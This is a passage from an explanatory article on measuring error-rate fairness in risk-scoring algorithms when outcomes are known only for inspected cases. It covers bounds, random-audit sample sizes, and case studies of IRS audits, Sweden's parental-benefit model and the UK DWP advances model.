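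It is doubtful that the two outcomes agree as often among refused applicants as among approved ones. Nearly all approved applicants pay both debts, so their outcomes almost always agree. Refused applicants are riskier, and their card and mortgage outcomes may agree less often. If the agreement rate among them were 85%, the range in the example would be 5–25%.

Quasi-random assignment of decision-makers is another source of limits, because each judge's records then give a range for the same overall risk. The lower end is the share of the judge's defendants who were released and committed misconduct. The upper end adds everyone the judge detained. Economists call the assignment an instrumental variable, because it changes who is observed without otherwise affecting the outcome. Here are the ranges for the three invented judges from the earlier projection example:

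| Judge's release rate | Misconduct among released | Possible misconduct risk among all defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27% | 19–49% |
| 80% | 30% | 24–44% |
| 90% | 33% | 30–40% |

The true risk must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 30% and 40%. Projection gave 36%. The most lenient judge's records also limit the algorithm's TPR to between 25% and 50%, and projection again gave 36%. These bounds hold even if judges rank defendants differently or differ in skill, and they don't depend on the shape of a curve. For courts with two decision-makers, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) adapts an older result that gives the narrowest range the data and random assignment allow for the overall risk.

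The method is of little use when every decision-maker inspects few cases. The hypothetical tax examiner audits 3% of returns and finds understatements in 35% of those, so the overall share of understated returns could be anywhere between 1% and 98%.

### From limits on risk to limits on error rates

For some measures of accuracy, an auditor can find the worst case by considering each case separately. The failure rate, for example, is a plain average over all defendants, and it is highest when every uninspected defendant whom the algorithm would release has the highest risk the limits allow. TPR and FPR are harder to bound because they are ratios, and the unknown δ(x) appears in both halves:

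TPR = E[Ŷ(μ(X) + (1 − e(X))δ(X))] / E[μ(X) + (1 − e(X))δ(X)].

Raising the risk of flagged cases adds the same amount to the TPR's numerator and denominator, which raises the TPR, while raising the risk of unflagged cases adds only to the denominator, which lowers it. The TPR is therefore highest when risk is at its upper limit for flagged cases and its lower limit for unflagged ones, as in the tax example.

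The solution is less obvious if the auditor wants to bound the average risk score among people with Y = 1. Assuming that a person is riskier raises that average only if the person's score is above it, and the auditor does not yet know the average. The average is a ratio, and Rambachan and colleagues use a standard change of variables to turn the problem of bounding it into a linear program, which computers solve easily. In their simulations with as few as 500 cases, the estimated bounds on a true positive rate were on average within half a percentage point of the correct ones.

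If the auditor sets limits for each group separately, the largest possible gap between groups is the upper bound for group a minus the lower bound for group b, and the smallest is the lower bound for group a minus the upper bound for group b. In the earlier false alarm, the algorithm has a TPR of 60% in both groups, but the agency audits 5% of unflagged returns in group a and 20% in group b. With the "half to twice" limits, the bounds on the TPR are 41–77% in group a and 43–75% in group b, so the gap could be as large as 34 or 35 points in either direction.

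Much of that width comes from allowing hidden information to have opposite effects in the two groups. If the auditor assumes that the multiples, though unknown, are the same in both groups, the gap must lie between −2 and +3 points. This would nearly settle the audit, but it requires that staff used their private information in the same way for both groups, which a fairness auditor may have good reason to doubt.

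### Credit scores and income in Australia

Rambachan and colleagues tested their method on 372,346 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, from the same two years as the much smaller set Coston and colleagues used. The bank had funded about a third of them, and again 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. They trained a credit score on some of the funded loans and evaluated it on other applications. They assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as funded ones with the same features (Γ₁ = 1), then raised the upper multiple Γ₂ step by step.

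Assuming no unobserved confounding (Γ₂ = 1), the score seemed less accurate for poorer applicants. Its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (coded 0 or 1), was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The ranges for the two groups begin to overlap at Γ₂ = 1.69. This breakdown value is the smallest departure from missing at random at which equal accuracy is consistent with the data.

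At the breakdown value of 1.69, the ranges overlap only if hidden information affects the two groups differently. Among applicants with predicted risks below 50%, unfunded people with higher incomes would have to default 1.69 times as often as similar funded people, while unfunded people with lower incomes defaulted no more often than similar funded ones. If the multiple were 1.69 in both groups, a disparity would remain, so the finding is more robust than it seems from the breakdown value alone.

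The result also depends heavily on the measure of accuracy. By AUC, the score ranked poorer applicants slightly better than richer ones (0.616 against 0.603). At Γ₂ = 1.25 the ranges were 0.581–0.654 and 0.567–0.653, so the data could not establish a difference. Mean squared error usually rises when defaults are more common, even if a score ranks people equally well, which may explain why the two measures disagree. The errors are surprisingly large, since predicting a 2% risk for everyone would give an error of about 0.02 among borrowers with a 2% default rate. The study is better evidence of how to use the method than of how the bank's own scores treat poorer customers.

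Hidden differences could still change who gets a loan. The paper builds a cautious score from the highest default risks possible when Γ₂ = 2. If a lender funded only the third of applications with the lowest predicted risk, switching from the ordinary score to the cautious one would reverse the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

The study did not report breakdown values for gaps in TPR, but the tax example shows how they work. Suppose the agency audits 80% of flagged and 5% of unflagged returns in two equal groups, and the estimated TPRs under missing at random are 60% and 80%. If the auditor allows multiples from 1/Γ to Γ, the two groups' ranges of possible TPRs meet at a Γ of about 1.5. So fairly modest hidden differences between audited and unaudited returns could produce even a 20-point gap.

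### Is there a fairer algorithm?

Regulators may also want to know whether an institution could have used a better algorithm. US employment law, for example, can prohibit a selection practice that disadvantages a protected group if another practice would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory effect. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, formalise this question with a fairness-accuracy frontier. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other algorithm with the same inputs is at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects.

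Missing outcomes make this comparison difficult, because they affect the measured accuracy of the current algorithm and of every possible alternative. Liu and colleagues solved the problem without restricting how inspectors chose cases, but only when accuracy is the share of cases classified correctly and fairness is statistical parity, which compares how often the algorithm flags each group. An auditor can calculate statistical parity without knowing any outcomes, so only accuracy is uncertain.

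Liu and colleagues' test fills in each missing outcome with the current algorithm's own decision. The algorithm then counts as correct in every uninspected case, which makes it as hard as possible for an alternative to do better. If an alternative is still more accurate for both groups and no less fair, it will remain so whatever the missing outcomes are. They also show how to construct the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement in accuracy for both groups.

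For example, suppose an algorithm flags 1,000 returns of a certain kind in each of two equally large groups. In each group, the agency audits 900 of these returns and finds that 200 understate tax. Flagging was a mistake for the other 700 audited returns. Not flagging would be a mistake for the 200 that understate tax and for at most 100 unaudited returns. So whatever the unaudited returns contain, the agency would make at least 400 fewer mistakes in each group by not flagging returns of this kind, and the difference in flag rates between the groups would stay the same.

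Such a guarantee requires known mistakes to make up more than half of all cases of at least one type, including uninspected cases. The main tax example falls just short, with 720 known mistakes among 1,500 flagged returns. Only 5% of its unflagged returns are audited, so known mistakes cannot reach half of them and no guarantee is possible there. The theorem also requires every type of case to include some inspected positives and some inspected negatives, so overlap is still needed.

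The choice of accuracy measure is a more basic limitation. Counting correct classifications treats a missed offender and a false alarm as equally bad. By that standard, flagging nobody would be an improvement on the invented algorithm, with 1,000 mistakes per 10,000 returns instead of 1,300, but no tax authority would accept that. The result also does not cover gaps in TPR or FPR.

If outcomes are missing at random and overlap holds, Liu and colleagues can identify the exact frontier for a much wider choice of accuracy and fairness measures. They estimate it by inverse probability weighting, with a correction for errors in the fitted models, and test statistically whether a fairer alternative exists. Their main version of the missing-at-random assumption also requires that inspection be unrelated to group among people with the same features. A weaker version allows inspectors to treat groups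 differently, provided that overlap holds within each group. Neither version holds under unobserved confounding. In their October 2026 draft, they do not apply the method to real records.

### Are the bounds too wide to act on?

A TPR range of 5.6% to 97.5% does not help a regulator decide what to do. Wide ranges can also favour the institution under audit, which can point out that the data do not prove a disparity. Narrower ranges depend on multiples that somebody has to choose, and an auditor could choose them to support a preferred conclusion.

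The usual reply is that the width of the range shows how much the data leave unknown. A single estimate based on missing at random is more precise only because it adds an assumption that the auditor can't test directly. In the tax example, that assumption reduces a range of 92 points to a single value of 60%. The range also shows that "no proven disparity" is a weak defence, because records that allow a gap of zero may also allow a gap of 30 points.

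This reply gives a convincing reason to report the bounds, but no way to act on them. Breakdown values help more with that. Loan officers may have no opinion about the range of a TPR, but they can discuss whether refused applicants are likely to be 1.7 times as risky as approved applicants with the same file. Publishing results for many multiples also makes it harder to hide the choice of a convenient one. And some conclusions hold across the whole range. In the tax example, the FPR is about 10% under any of the moderate assumptions, and Liu and colleagues can guarantee an improvement when most cases of some kind have known outcomes.

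The objection remains strong where institutions inspect very few unflagged cases. Auditors there must either report a range too wide to guide a decision or assume limits they can barely justify.

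## How much does a random sample of inspections solve?

An institution can avoid both wide bounds and untestable assumptions by choosing some inspections at random. If the invented tax agency audits every return with the same probability, inspection is unrelated to the flag, the true outcome, the taxpayer's race and everything else about the return, including staff suspicions, tips and features that nobody recorded. Both inspection ratios equal 1, so the error rates among inspected cases match the population rates on average.

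The audit probability doesn't have to be the same for every return. Suppose the agency randomly audits 80% of flagged returns and 5% of the others. A fairness auditor can then recover the true TPR of 60% by inverse probability weighting. The agency set the probabilities, so the weights are known and outcomes are missing at random by construction. Overlap holds as long as no probability is zero.

The agency must record each return's probability of being selected when it makes the draw, since an auditor may be unable to reconstruct it later. Staff must also complete the audits that the lottery assigns, because dropping the difficult ones would reintroduce selection bias.

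### How large a sample an audit needs

Random choice removes the bias but leaves chance error, and the TPR depends only on the cases with Y = 1. If a random sample contains m of them, the standard error of the TPR (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is

√(TPR × (1 − TPR) / m).

If 10% of returns contain understatements, 1,000 random audits will include about 100 such returns. A true positive rate (TPR) of 60% then has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points. For the gap in TPR between two groups with 1,000 audits each, the standard error is √(4.9² + 4.9²) = 6.9 points, and the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way. A fairness audit with samples of this size could easily miss a true gap of 10 points.

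| Share of cases with Y = 1 | Positives in 1,000 inspections | Standard error of the TPR, one group | 95% margin for the gap, 1,000 inspections per group | Inspections per group for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 4.9 points | 14 points | 7,400 |
| 5% | 50 | 6.9 points | 19 points | 14,800 |
| 1% | 10 | 15.5 points | 43 points | 74,000 |

The margins in the last row are approximate because the formula works poorly with ten positives. Margins are also wider when one group is small. If one group makes up 12% of the population, 2,000 random audits will include about 240 of its members, and the margin for the TPR gap at 10% prevalence rises from 14 points to 21. An agency that records group membership can avoid this by drawing 1,000 returns from each group, but the IRS does not record race.

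False positive rates can be measured with a much smaller sample than true positive rates, because most cases are negative. The same 1,000 audits include about 900 correct returns, so an FPR of 10% has a standard error of one percentage point, and the gap between two such groups has a margin of error of about three points. An auditor concerned mainly with innocent people may therefore get a useful answer from a sample too small to compare TPRs.

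### Why missed cases dominate the uncertainty

In a stratified sample, the agency divides cases into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose it stratifies by the flag. Let p₁ be the share of flagged returns that understate tax (40%) and p₀ the share of unflagged ones (4.7%), and let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers it audits. In a large population, the standard error of the weighted TPR is approximately

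TPR × (1 − TPR) × √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₀)/(n₀p₀)].

The product n₁p₁ is the expected number of understated returns found among the flagged returns, and n₀p₀ is the expected number of misses found among the rest. Each term is therefore slightly less than 1 divided by the corresponding expected number, so the rarer kind of discovery contributes most of the error.

| Audits of flagged returns | Audits of unflagged returns | Misses found | Standard error of the TPR | Share of the variance due to unflagged returns |
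|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 9 | 7.7 points | 98% |
| 150 | 850 | 40 | 4.4 points | 70% |
| 214 | 786 | 37 | 4.3 points | 79% |
| All | 1,000 | 47 | 3.4 points | 100% |

The first row resembles the split an enforcement agency would choose, and it gives the least precise estimate of the TPR, because each miss found among the unflagged returns represents 23 times as many returns as an understated return found among the flagged ones. The second row has the same mix as the population. The third is the best possible split of 1,000 audits, but it is hardly better than the second, so stratifying by the flag alone gains little. In the last row, the agency already audits every flagged return to collect tax, so the random audits can all go to unflagged returns. With 500 of them, the standard error would be 4.8 points, about the same as with 1,000 audits drawn from all returns.

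The agency can make the estimate more precise by also dividing the unflagged returns by risk. Suppose the riskiest 12% of them contain three-quarters of the misses. If the agency still audits every flagged return and gives this riskier stratum 350 of the 1,000 random audits, the standard error falls from 3.4 points to 2.5. Without the extra strata, it would need almost 1,900 random audits to do as well. If the risk ranking is poor, the estimate loses precision but stays correct on average, because the weights depend on each return's chance of being audited, not on the accuracy of the ranking. With outcome modelling, a poor ranking could bias the estimate.

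If 1% of returns were understated, 1,000 random audits would find about ten of them, six that the algorithm flagged and four that it missed. The estimated TPR would then be 60%, but it would be 75% with two misses instead of four, and 46% with seven.

### Random audits of US taxpayers

The IRS has long audited some returns at random. Laffie's *National Research Program* reports that an earlier program ended amid cost overruns and complaints that it was intrusive. The IRS established its replacement, the National Research Program, in 2000. For the traditional sample, the IRS grouped returns by characteristics such as reported income, self-employment and claims for certain tax credits, then drew returns at random from each group, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The first sample deliberately included extra high-income returns, according to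 Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure*, and researchers use sampling weights to restore the national mix.

Black and colleagues used the random audits for 2010 to 2014 to compare who misreports with whom the IRS audits. They counted a return as misreported if it understated tax by more than $200. The share of misreported returns rose fairly steadily with income, and the average understatement was largest in the top tenth of incomes. Yet after 2010, the IRS audited people with incomes of about $6,700 to $26,000 more often than people in any higher tenth of the income distribution. The agency's ordinary records are enough to calculate the audit rates, but only random audits could show that misreporting was more common at higher incomes.

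Black and colleagues also used the random audits to test selection rules that the IRS had never tried, since the sample contains outcomes for returns that no rule would have chosen. Each rule selected 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate for those years. A random forest, a machine-learning method, trained to predict whether a return was misreported would have raised $3.05 billion a year in revenue. Training it to satisfy equal opportunity across income groups cut that to $0.69 billion, and equalized odds cut it to $0.53 billion. The final selections still did not fully meet these criteria, because the researchers applied them to the model's predictions and the audit budget then covered only the highest-ranked returns. A model trained to predict the amount of the understatement instead would have raised $10.22 billion and moved audits towards people with high incomes, but 23.3% of its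 audits would have found no substantial understatement, up from 3.5%.

These revenue figures may be imprecise. The researchers tested the rules on a quarter of the sample, about 18,000 returns, and 0.644% of that is only 116 returns if all have equal weight.

### Which findings about race needed random audits

Elzayn and colleagues' best-known result is that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. They did not need random audits to find this, because the rate at which the IRS audits each group, P(D = 1 | A), can be calculated without knowing the true outcomes. They used about 148 million returns for 2014 and a record of which ones the IRS had audited.

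The researchers had no data on race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then measured the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. One method counts each return as partly Black and partly non-Black, in proportion to that probability, and gives a gap of 0.81 percentage points (1.24% for Black taxpayers against 0.43% for others). The other fits a straight line relating audits to the probability, and gives a gap of 1.34 points.

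The true gap lies between the two estimates if Black taxpayers are audited more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and if audits become more common as that probability rises among people of the same race. North Carolina voter records, which gave the self-reported race of about 2.5 million matched taxpayers, supported both conditions. The range of 2.9 to 4.7 is thus another case of partial identification, though here the unknown is race rather than the tax outcome.

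Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for workers on low and middle incomes. That finding too needed only ordinary records. To ask whether Black claimants faced more audits because they understated more tax, however, the researchers needed outcomes for people whom the IRS had not chosen. Writing K for the amount understated, they used Bayes' rule:

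P(D = 1 | K, A) = P(K | D = 1, A) × P(D = 1 | A) / P(K | A).

(The paper uses Y for being audited, which is D here.) For the audit rate at each level of understatement, the ordinary audits and the returns supply the numerator, but only the random audits can supply the denominator, which is the distribution of understatements in the whole group. The estimated rate was higher for Black claimants at every level. If selection for audit counts as the flag, comparing these rates is close to comparing true positive rates.

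The researchers also used the random audits to simulate other ways to select 1.45% of EITC claimants, the actual audit rate. The percentages below use the first of their two methods for race.

| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest understatement, if known in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% |
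| Largest predicted understatement | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaim of credits, if known in advance | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

Only the first row could be calculated without random audits. The other rows support the conclusion that much of the disparity comes from a decision to look for overclaimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. Black claimants more often claimed a child who did not meet the rules, while the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

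This explanation is less certain than the disparity itself. The IRS keeps its selection method confidential, so the evidence comes partly from a simulation in which searching for overclaimed credits produces a similar gap. The simulation also selects few returns. According to GAO, the yearly samples used to include more than 2,500 EITC returns. Five such years would give at least 12,500, and selecting 1.45% of those would yield about 180.

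### Shrinking samples and missed evasion

The IRS has since cut the programme's yearly sample from about 14,200 returns for 2015 to 3,400 for 2016, and it has mostly stayed near 4,000. The redesigned version includes fewer than 500 EITC returns, which would make a fairness audit much less precise. According to Stanford HAI's (2023) summary of the race study, Black taxpayers make 21% of EITC claims. Elzayn and colleagues found that about 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others had wrongly claimed a dependant. Suppose an algorithm catches 60% of these errors in both groups. The margin of error on the TPR gap would be about 10 percentage points with 2,500 random audits of EITC returns, and about 22 points with 500. Uncertainty about taxpayers' race would widen both margins.

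Even random audits miss some evasion. To adjust for this, IRS researchers compare examiners with one another and estimate what the best would have found. For 2014 to 2016, this adjustment raised estimated underreporting of individual income tax from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. GAO notes that the method may overstate or understate what examiners miss, and that the IRS cannot check the estimate by auditing the same taxpayer twice.

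Evasion that examiners miss biases the TPR only if they detect understatements at different rates among flagged and unflagged returns. The ratio of the two detection rates then multiplies the odds of the TPR, just as the inspection ratio does. If examiners detected 90% of the understated returns that the algorithm had flagged but only 60% of those it had not, perhaps because the unflagged returns were more complex, a true TPR of 60% would appear as 69% even in a perfectly random sample.

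### Combining targeted and random inspection

Agencies traditionally run two programmes, one to catch offenders and one to measure how many there are. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a complete population and used each selection method to choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice, and the researchers used them to improve each method's next predictions.

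The simplest method, greedy, always audits the returns with the largest predicted understatements. A second, epsilon-greedy, makes each choice at random with a small fixed probability and otherwise takes the return with the highest prediction. The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, groups returns into strata by predicted understatement. It picks a stratum at random, favoring riskier strata, and then picks a return at random within it. Every return has a known chance of selection, so weighting gives an estimate that is correct on average.

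The table gives results for the whole period. Bias and spread are for the estimated average understatement, expressed as percentages of the true value. Spread is the standard deviation over 20 repetitions.

| Method | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy, estimate from its model | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
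| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from its model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from its random audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more cautious version | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found over three times as much tax as random audits and almost removed the bias, while raising about 7% less revenue than the greedy method. But its estimates varied so much that a single estimate would typically be about 25% off, compared with 19% for the greedy method and 10% for epsilon-greedy with its model. Henderson and colleagues prefer the unbiased method because public agencies need estimates they can defend as statistically valid. A fairness auditor has another reason to prefer it. Pooling several years of data averages out chance errors, but it may not remove a model's errors, which can persist from year to year and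 differ between groups.

The experiment measured unpaid tax, not error rates. A fairness auditor who knew the selection probabilities could calculate the TPR and FPR of any algorithm from the same records. But if most audits go to the riskiest returns, few will be left to find the noncompliant returns that the algorithm misses. The researchers warn that the greedy method might do worse in a larger population, because the variety in their data made it explore by accident.

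The IRS began a pilot along similar lines with returns for 2019. GAO describes two samples chosen with the help of machine learning. The first has 1,500 returns a year, drawn at random within strata so that any return could be selected. The second has 2,500 returns and favours those likely to owe much more tax, so it cannot represent all returns on its own. The agency dropped its traditional sampling after 2019, before it had evaluated the replacement, and GAO found the documentation of the models incomplete. This could be a serious problem for later auditors if the selection probabilities are among the missing records.

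The IRS also hopes to make up for smaller random samples by adding data from its ordinary audits. IRS researchers presented one such approach, with "statistical controls for bias", at the *2022 IRS/TPC Research Conference* (IRS and Tax Policy Center, 2022). Adding these audits can improve precision, but researchers must then model how staff chose them, which a random sample alone doesn't require.

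The future of the programme is uncertain. In the staff cuts of 2025, the agency's research division lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The IRS uses the random audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between tax owed and tax paid on time, and had planned to publish a new estimate in autumn 2025. *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the estimate had still not appeared by September 2026.

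### The burden on innocent people

Random inspection deliberately subjects people to scrutiny without any reason to suspect them. If the invented agency drew 1,000 audits from all returns, it would audit 900 honest taxpayers, compared with 600 if it drew them from flagged returns. Research audits are also more demanding than most because examiners check the return almost line by line. Low-income families may have to wait for a refund they need for rent. Laffie reports that in the first round of the National Research Program, the IRS selected nearly 90% of 46,007 cases for face-to-face audits, although it had hoped to handle more of them less intrusively.

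Defenders of random audits can point out that each person in a large country is very unlikely to face one, because the required sample size hardly depends on the size of the population. A sample of 4,000 is about one in 37,000 US individual returns. The agency can also reduce the burden by using information it already holds. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2003) says that the design of the IRS's programme was sound and appeared to meet the goal of limiting the burden on taxpayers. In the first round, the IRS accepted 5.5% of the returns as accurate without a full examination. This spared those taxpayers trouble but relied on a reviewer's judgment, so some of the returns may have been wrongly recorded as accurate.

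A stronger reply is that targeted inspection also burdens innocent people, and without a random sample nobody can tell how unequally that burden falls. Among EITC claimants, only random audits could show that differences in unpaid tax did not explain the racial disparity in audit rates. This argument justifies a random sample large enough to answer such questions, but not random audits whose results the agency never uses or publishes.

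The objection is much harder to answer in bail. A random inspection there means releasing someone whom a judge would have detained, which benefits the defendant but may endanger other people. Based on Arnold and colleagues' estimates for New York, if 200 detained defendants were released at random, roughly 120 to 135 of them would miss court or be arrested again, some possibly for a violent crime. In medicine, the patient bears the risk of an unnecessary biopsy. Doctors can ask for consent, but patients who agree may differ from those who refuse, which would reintroduce selection bias.

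One compromise is to randomise only where the decision is close. A court could release some borderline defendants by lottery, and a lender could do the same with applicants just below its approval threshold. This limits the harm, but it provides no outcomes for the people considered most dangerous or least creditworthy, so an auditor still needs bounds or assumptions for them. Assigning judges at random avoids releasing anyone solely for research, but it also provides no outcomes for people whom every judge would detain.

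## How have published audits of public systems handled uninspected cases?

Random inspections help a fairness audit only if someone uses them to calculate error rates for each group. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet did this for a machine-learning model at Sweden's Social Insurance Agency. The model selected which applicants for temporary parental benefit to investigate. This benefit pays parents who take time off work to care for a sick child. The analysis, published in November 2024, covered the model's selections from 2017.

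The agency had refused for three years to release data. The reporters eventually got the records from ISF, which supervises the agency and had used the records for a critical report in 2018.

### Random inspections in Sweden

The records cover 6,129 investigations, 5,082 of people the model selected and 1,047 of people the agency picked at random. People the model flagged make up 83% of the records but only 0.5% of the 977,730 people who applied that year. An auditor who pooled the two groups would probably have concluded that the model flags most people who make no mistakes.

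Lighthouse instead used the random inspections to estimate figures for all applicants. For example, men made up 43.94% of the random sample, which implies about 429,600 male applicants. Lighthouse then used the share of sampled men whose applications contained mistakes to estimate how many of all the men's applications had mistakes and how many did not. The FPR for men is the number of applications the model wrongly selected divided by the number without mistakes, and the TPR is the number it correctly selected divided by the number with mistakes.

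This table compares groups by dividing the first group's rate by the second's:

| Groups compared | Chance of being flagged | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a university degree | over 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

Among applicants who had made no mistakes, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as those with a Swedish background. An outcome test, which compares hit rates, would have suggested instead that the model was harder on people with a Swedish background, because investigators found mistakes more often among flagged people with a foreign background than among other flagged people (see the precision column).

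The FPR comparisons probably hold for the whole population of applicants, since most people in the random sample had made no mistakes. A rough calculation that allows for sampling error puts the ratio between women's and men's FPRs somewhere between 1.5 and 2. The TPRs are less certain.

The true positive rates are also very low. In a random sample that the agency used to estimate fraud, 20.2% of applications contained at least one day paid incorrectly. If that rate applied to all 977,730 applicants, the model would have caught only 2.6% of those with mistakes even if every flag had been correct. Comparing false negative rates would reveal little, because the model misses almost every mistake in any group.

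The published methodology does not state whether investigators examined random cases as closely as flagged ones. If they examined flagged people more closely, they would have found more mistakes there, and the estimated FPRs would be too low. The records show only whether someone made a mistake, not whether it was deliberate. In its fraud estimates, the agency counted any application with two or more incorrect days as fraud, which covered nearly a quarter of applications with mistakes. With a threshold of four days, the share would have been just over 6%. Many more people would count as wrongly flagged if the FPR were calculated for fraud rather than for mistakes.

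The agency later designed its own fairness test, which has two steps. The first compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. A group fails if its share has doubled, halved or changed by more than 30 percentage points. Only groups that fail go on to the second step, which compares their share of the model's selections with their share of the selections that uncovered a mistake. A group fails this step if the two shares differ by more than ten percentage points.

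Lighthouse applied both steps to the 2017 data. Only the group with higher education failed the first step, because its share had halved, and every group passed the second. The test is lenient. Men were 44% of applicants, so the model could have selected more than three women for every man and still passed. The test also does not use the results of the random inspections, so it cannot measure false positive rates.

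The agency did not dispute Lighthouse's analysis, but argued that being wrongly selected is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. That defence is weak if an investigation itself does harm, and Lighthouse's reporting describes parents left without money for essentials. Sweden's data protection authority became involved in June 2025, and the agency has since discontinued the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

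### Hit rates in Britain

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also reviews some unflagged cases at random, but it has published no error rates by group. It uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed the benefit Universal Credit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses the model's fairness between April 2024 and March 2025.

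Staff review the requests that the model flags, along with a random sample of unflagged requests, and decide whether to pay each one. Nobody tells them which requests the model flagged, so the flag should not influence their decisions. Many audits have to rely on weaker designs. However, DWP counts a flag as correct whenever staff refuse payment, so any staff mistakes become errors in the outcome data.

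For each group, DWP published two ratios. One compares how often the model flagged the group's requests with how often it flagged those of a comparison group. The other compares the groups' hit rates. DWP did not publish the hit rates themselves, but the ratios still reveal something about false positives. A wrongly flagged request is one that the model flagged and staff then approved. If the comparison group's hit rate is h, then

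ratio of wrongly flagged shares = flag ratio × (1 − hit-rate ratio × h) / (1 − h).

When fraud is rare, nearly all requests are honest, so this is close to the ratio of the two FPRs. The last two columns apply the formula with two possible values of h:

| Group and comparison group | Flag ratio | Hit-rate ratio | Approximate FPR ratio if h = 20% | Approximate FPR ratio if h = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
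| Aged 16–24 and 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Aged 55–65 and 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Non-UK and UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Couples and single people | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Reported illness and no reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Whichever value is right, honest applicants from outside the UK were therefore flagged at more than twice the rate of honest UK nationals. DWP noticed that this group and older applicants had higher flag rates but not higher hit rates, and it promised to retrain the model. The most extreme ratio was for people aged 66 and over, whom the model flagged 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, though the older group made only 0.1% of the requests.

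Couples had a slightly lower flag rate than single people and a far lower hit rate. DWP treated this as a good result, reasoning that if a group's flag rate and hit rate differ from the comparison group's in the same direction, the model is probably flagging the group in line with its fraud rate. But a hit rate cannot show how common fraud is in the whole group. If more than about 21% of the flags on single people were correct, honest couples were more likely to be flagged than honest single people.

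DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about unfair treatment, partly on the grounds that a false positive does applicants little harm. Among flagged requests that staff approved, the median delay was one day. This is a reasonable argument about the size of the harm, but a median does not show how long the slowest cases took.

### What the British sample could reveal

The published ratios cannot show whether the TPR differs between groups. The random sample of unflagged requests could help, but DWP reported no results from it by group.

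DWP did use the sample for one overall comparison. It combined equal numbers of randomly chosen flagged and unflagged requests, and reported that fraud was 2.9 times as common among flagged requests as in the combined sample. The raw sample could not produce a ratio above 2, because half of its requests were flagged and its fraud rate must therefore be at least half the rate among flagged requests. DWP presumably weighted the results to represent all requests, but the assessment does not explain how.

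If it did, the figure implies an upper limit on the TPR. By Bayes' rule,

TPR = share of requests flagged × (precision / share of all requests that are fraudulent).

The term in brackets is 2.9. The flag rate for people aged 66 and over cannot exceed 100%, so the rate for those aged 35 to 44 is at most 100/49.24, or about 2%. Given the other age groups' ratios, the overall flag rate must be less than 6%. The TPR is therefore at most about 17%, so the model misses at least five in six of the requests that staff would refuse. Other controls may catch some of these requests.

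The sample may be too small to support a much stronger conclusion. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Peter Schofield (2025), DWP's most senior official, told Parliament that the department had no formal programme of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. The department infers the cost of fraud in advances from its wider statistics, and for 2024–25 it estimated that cost at between zero and £60 million. Over three years, staff had refused about 7,000 requests that the model flagged.

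DWP also has incomplete demographic data on applicants. Questions about characteristics such as ethnicity and disability are optional for Universal Credit claimants, and fewer than 70% of those whose requests the model flagged answered them. DWP considered this too few to analyse. Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by UK equality law that it could examine.

### Audits with code but no outcomes

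In the Netherlands and France, Lighthouse obtained working code for risk-scoring models but never learned whether the people the models flagged had broken any rules, the reverse of its situation in Sweden. Lighthouse Reports (2023) describes using freedom-of-information laws and the courts to get technical details of such systems, including one in Rotterdam. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine* explains that the newspaper Le Monde obtained the source code of three models that the French family benefits agency, CNAF, had used between 2010 and 2023.

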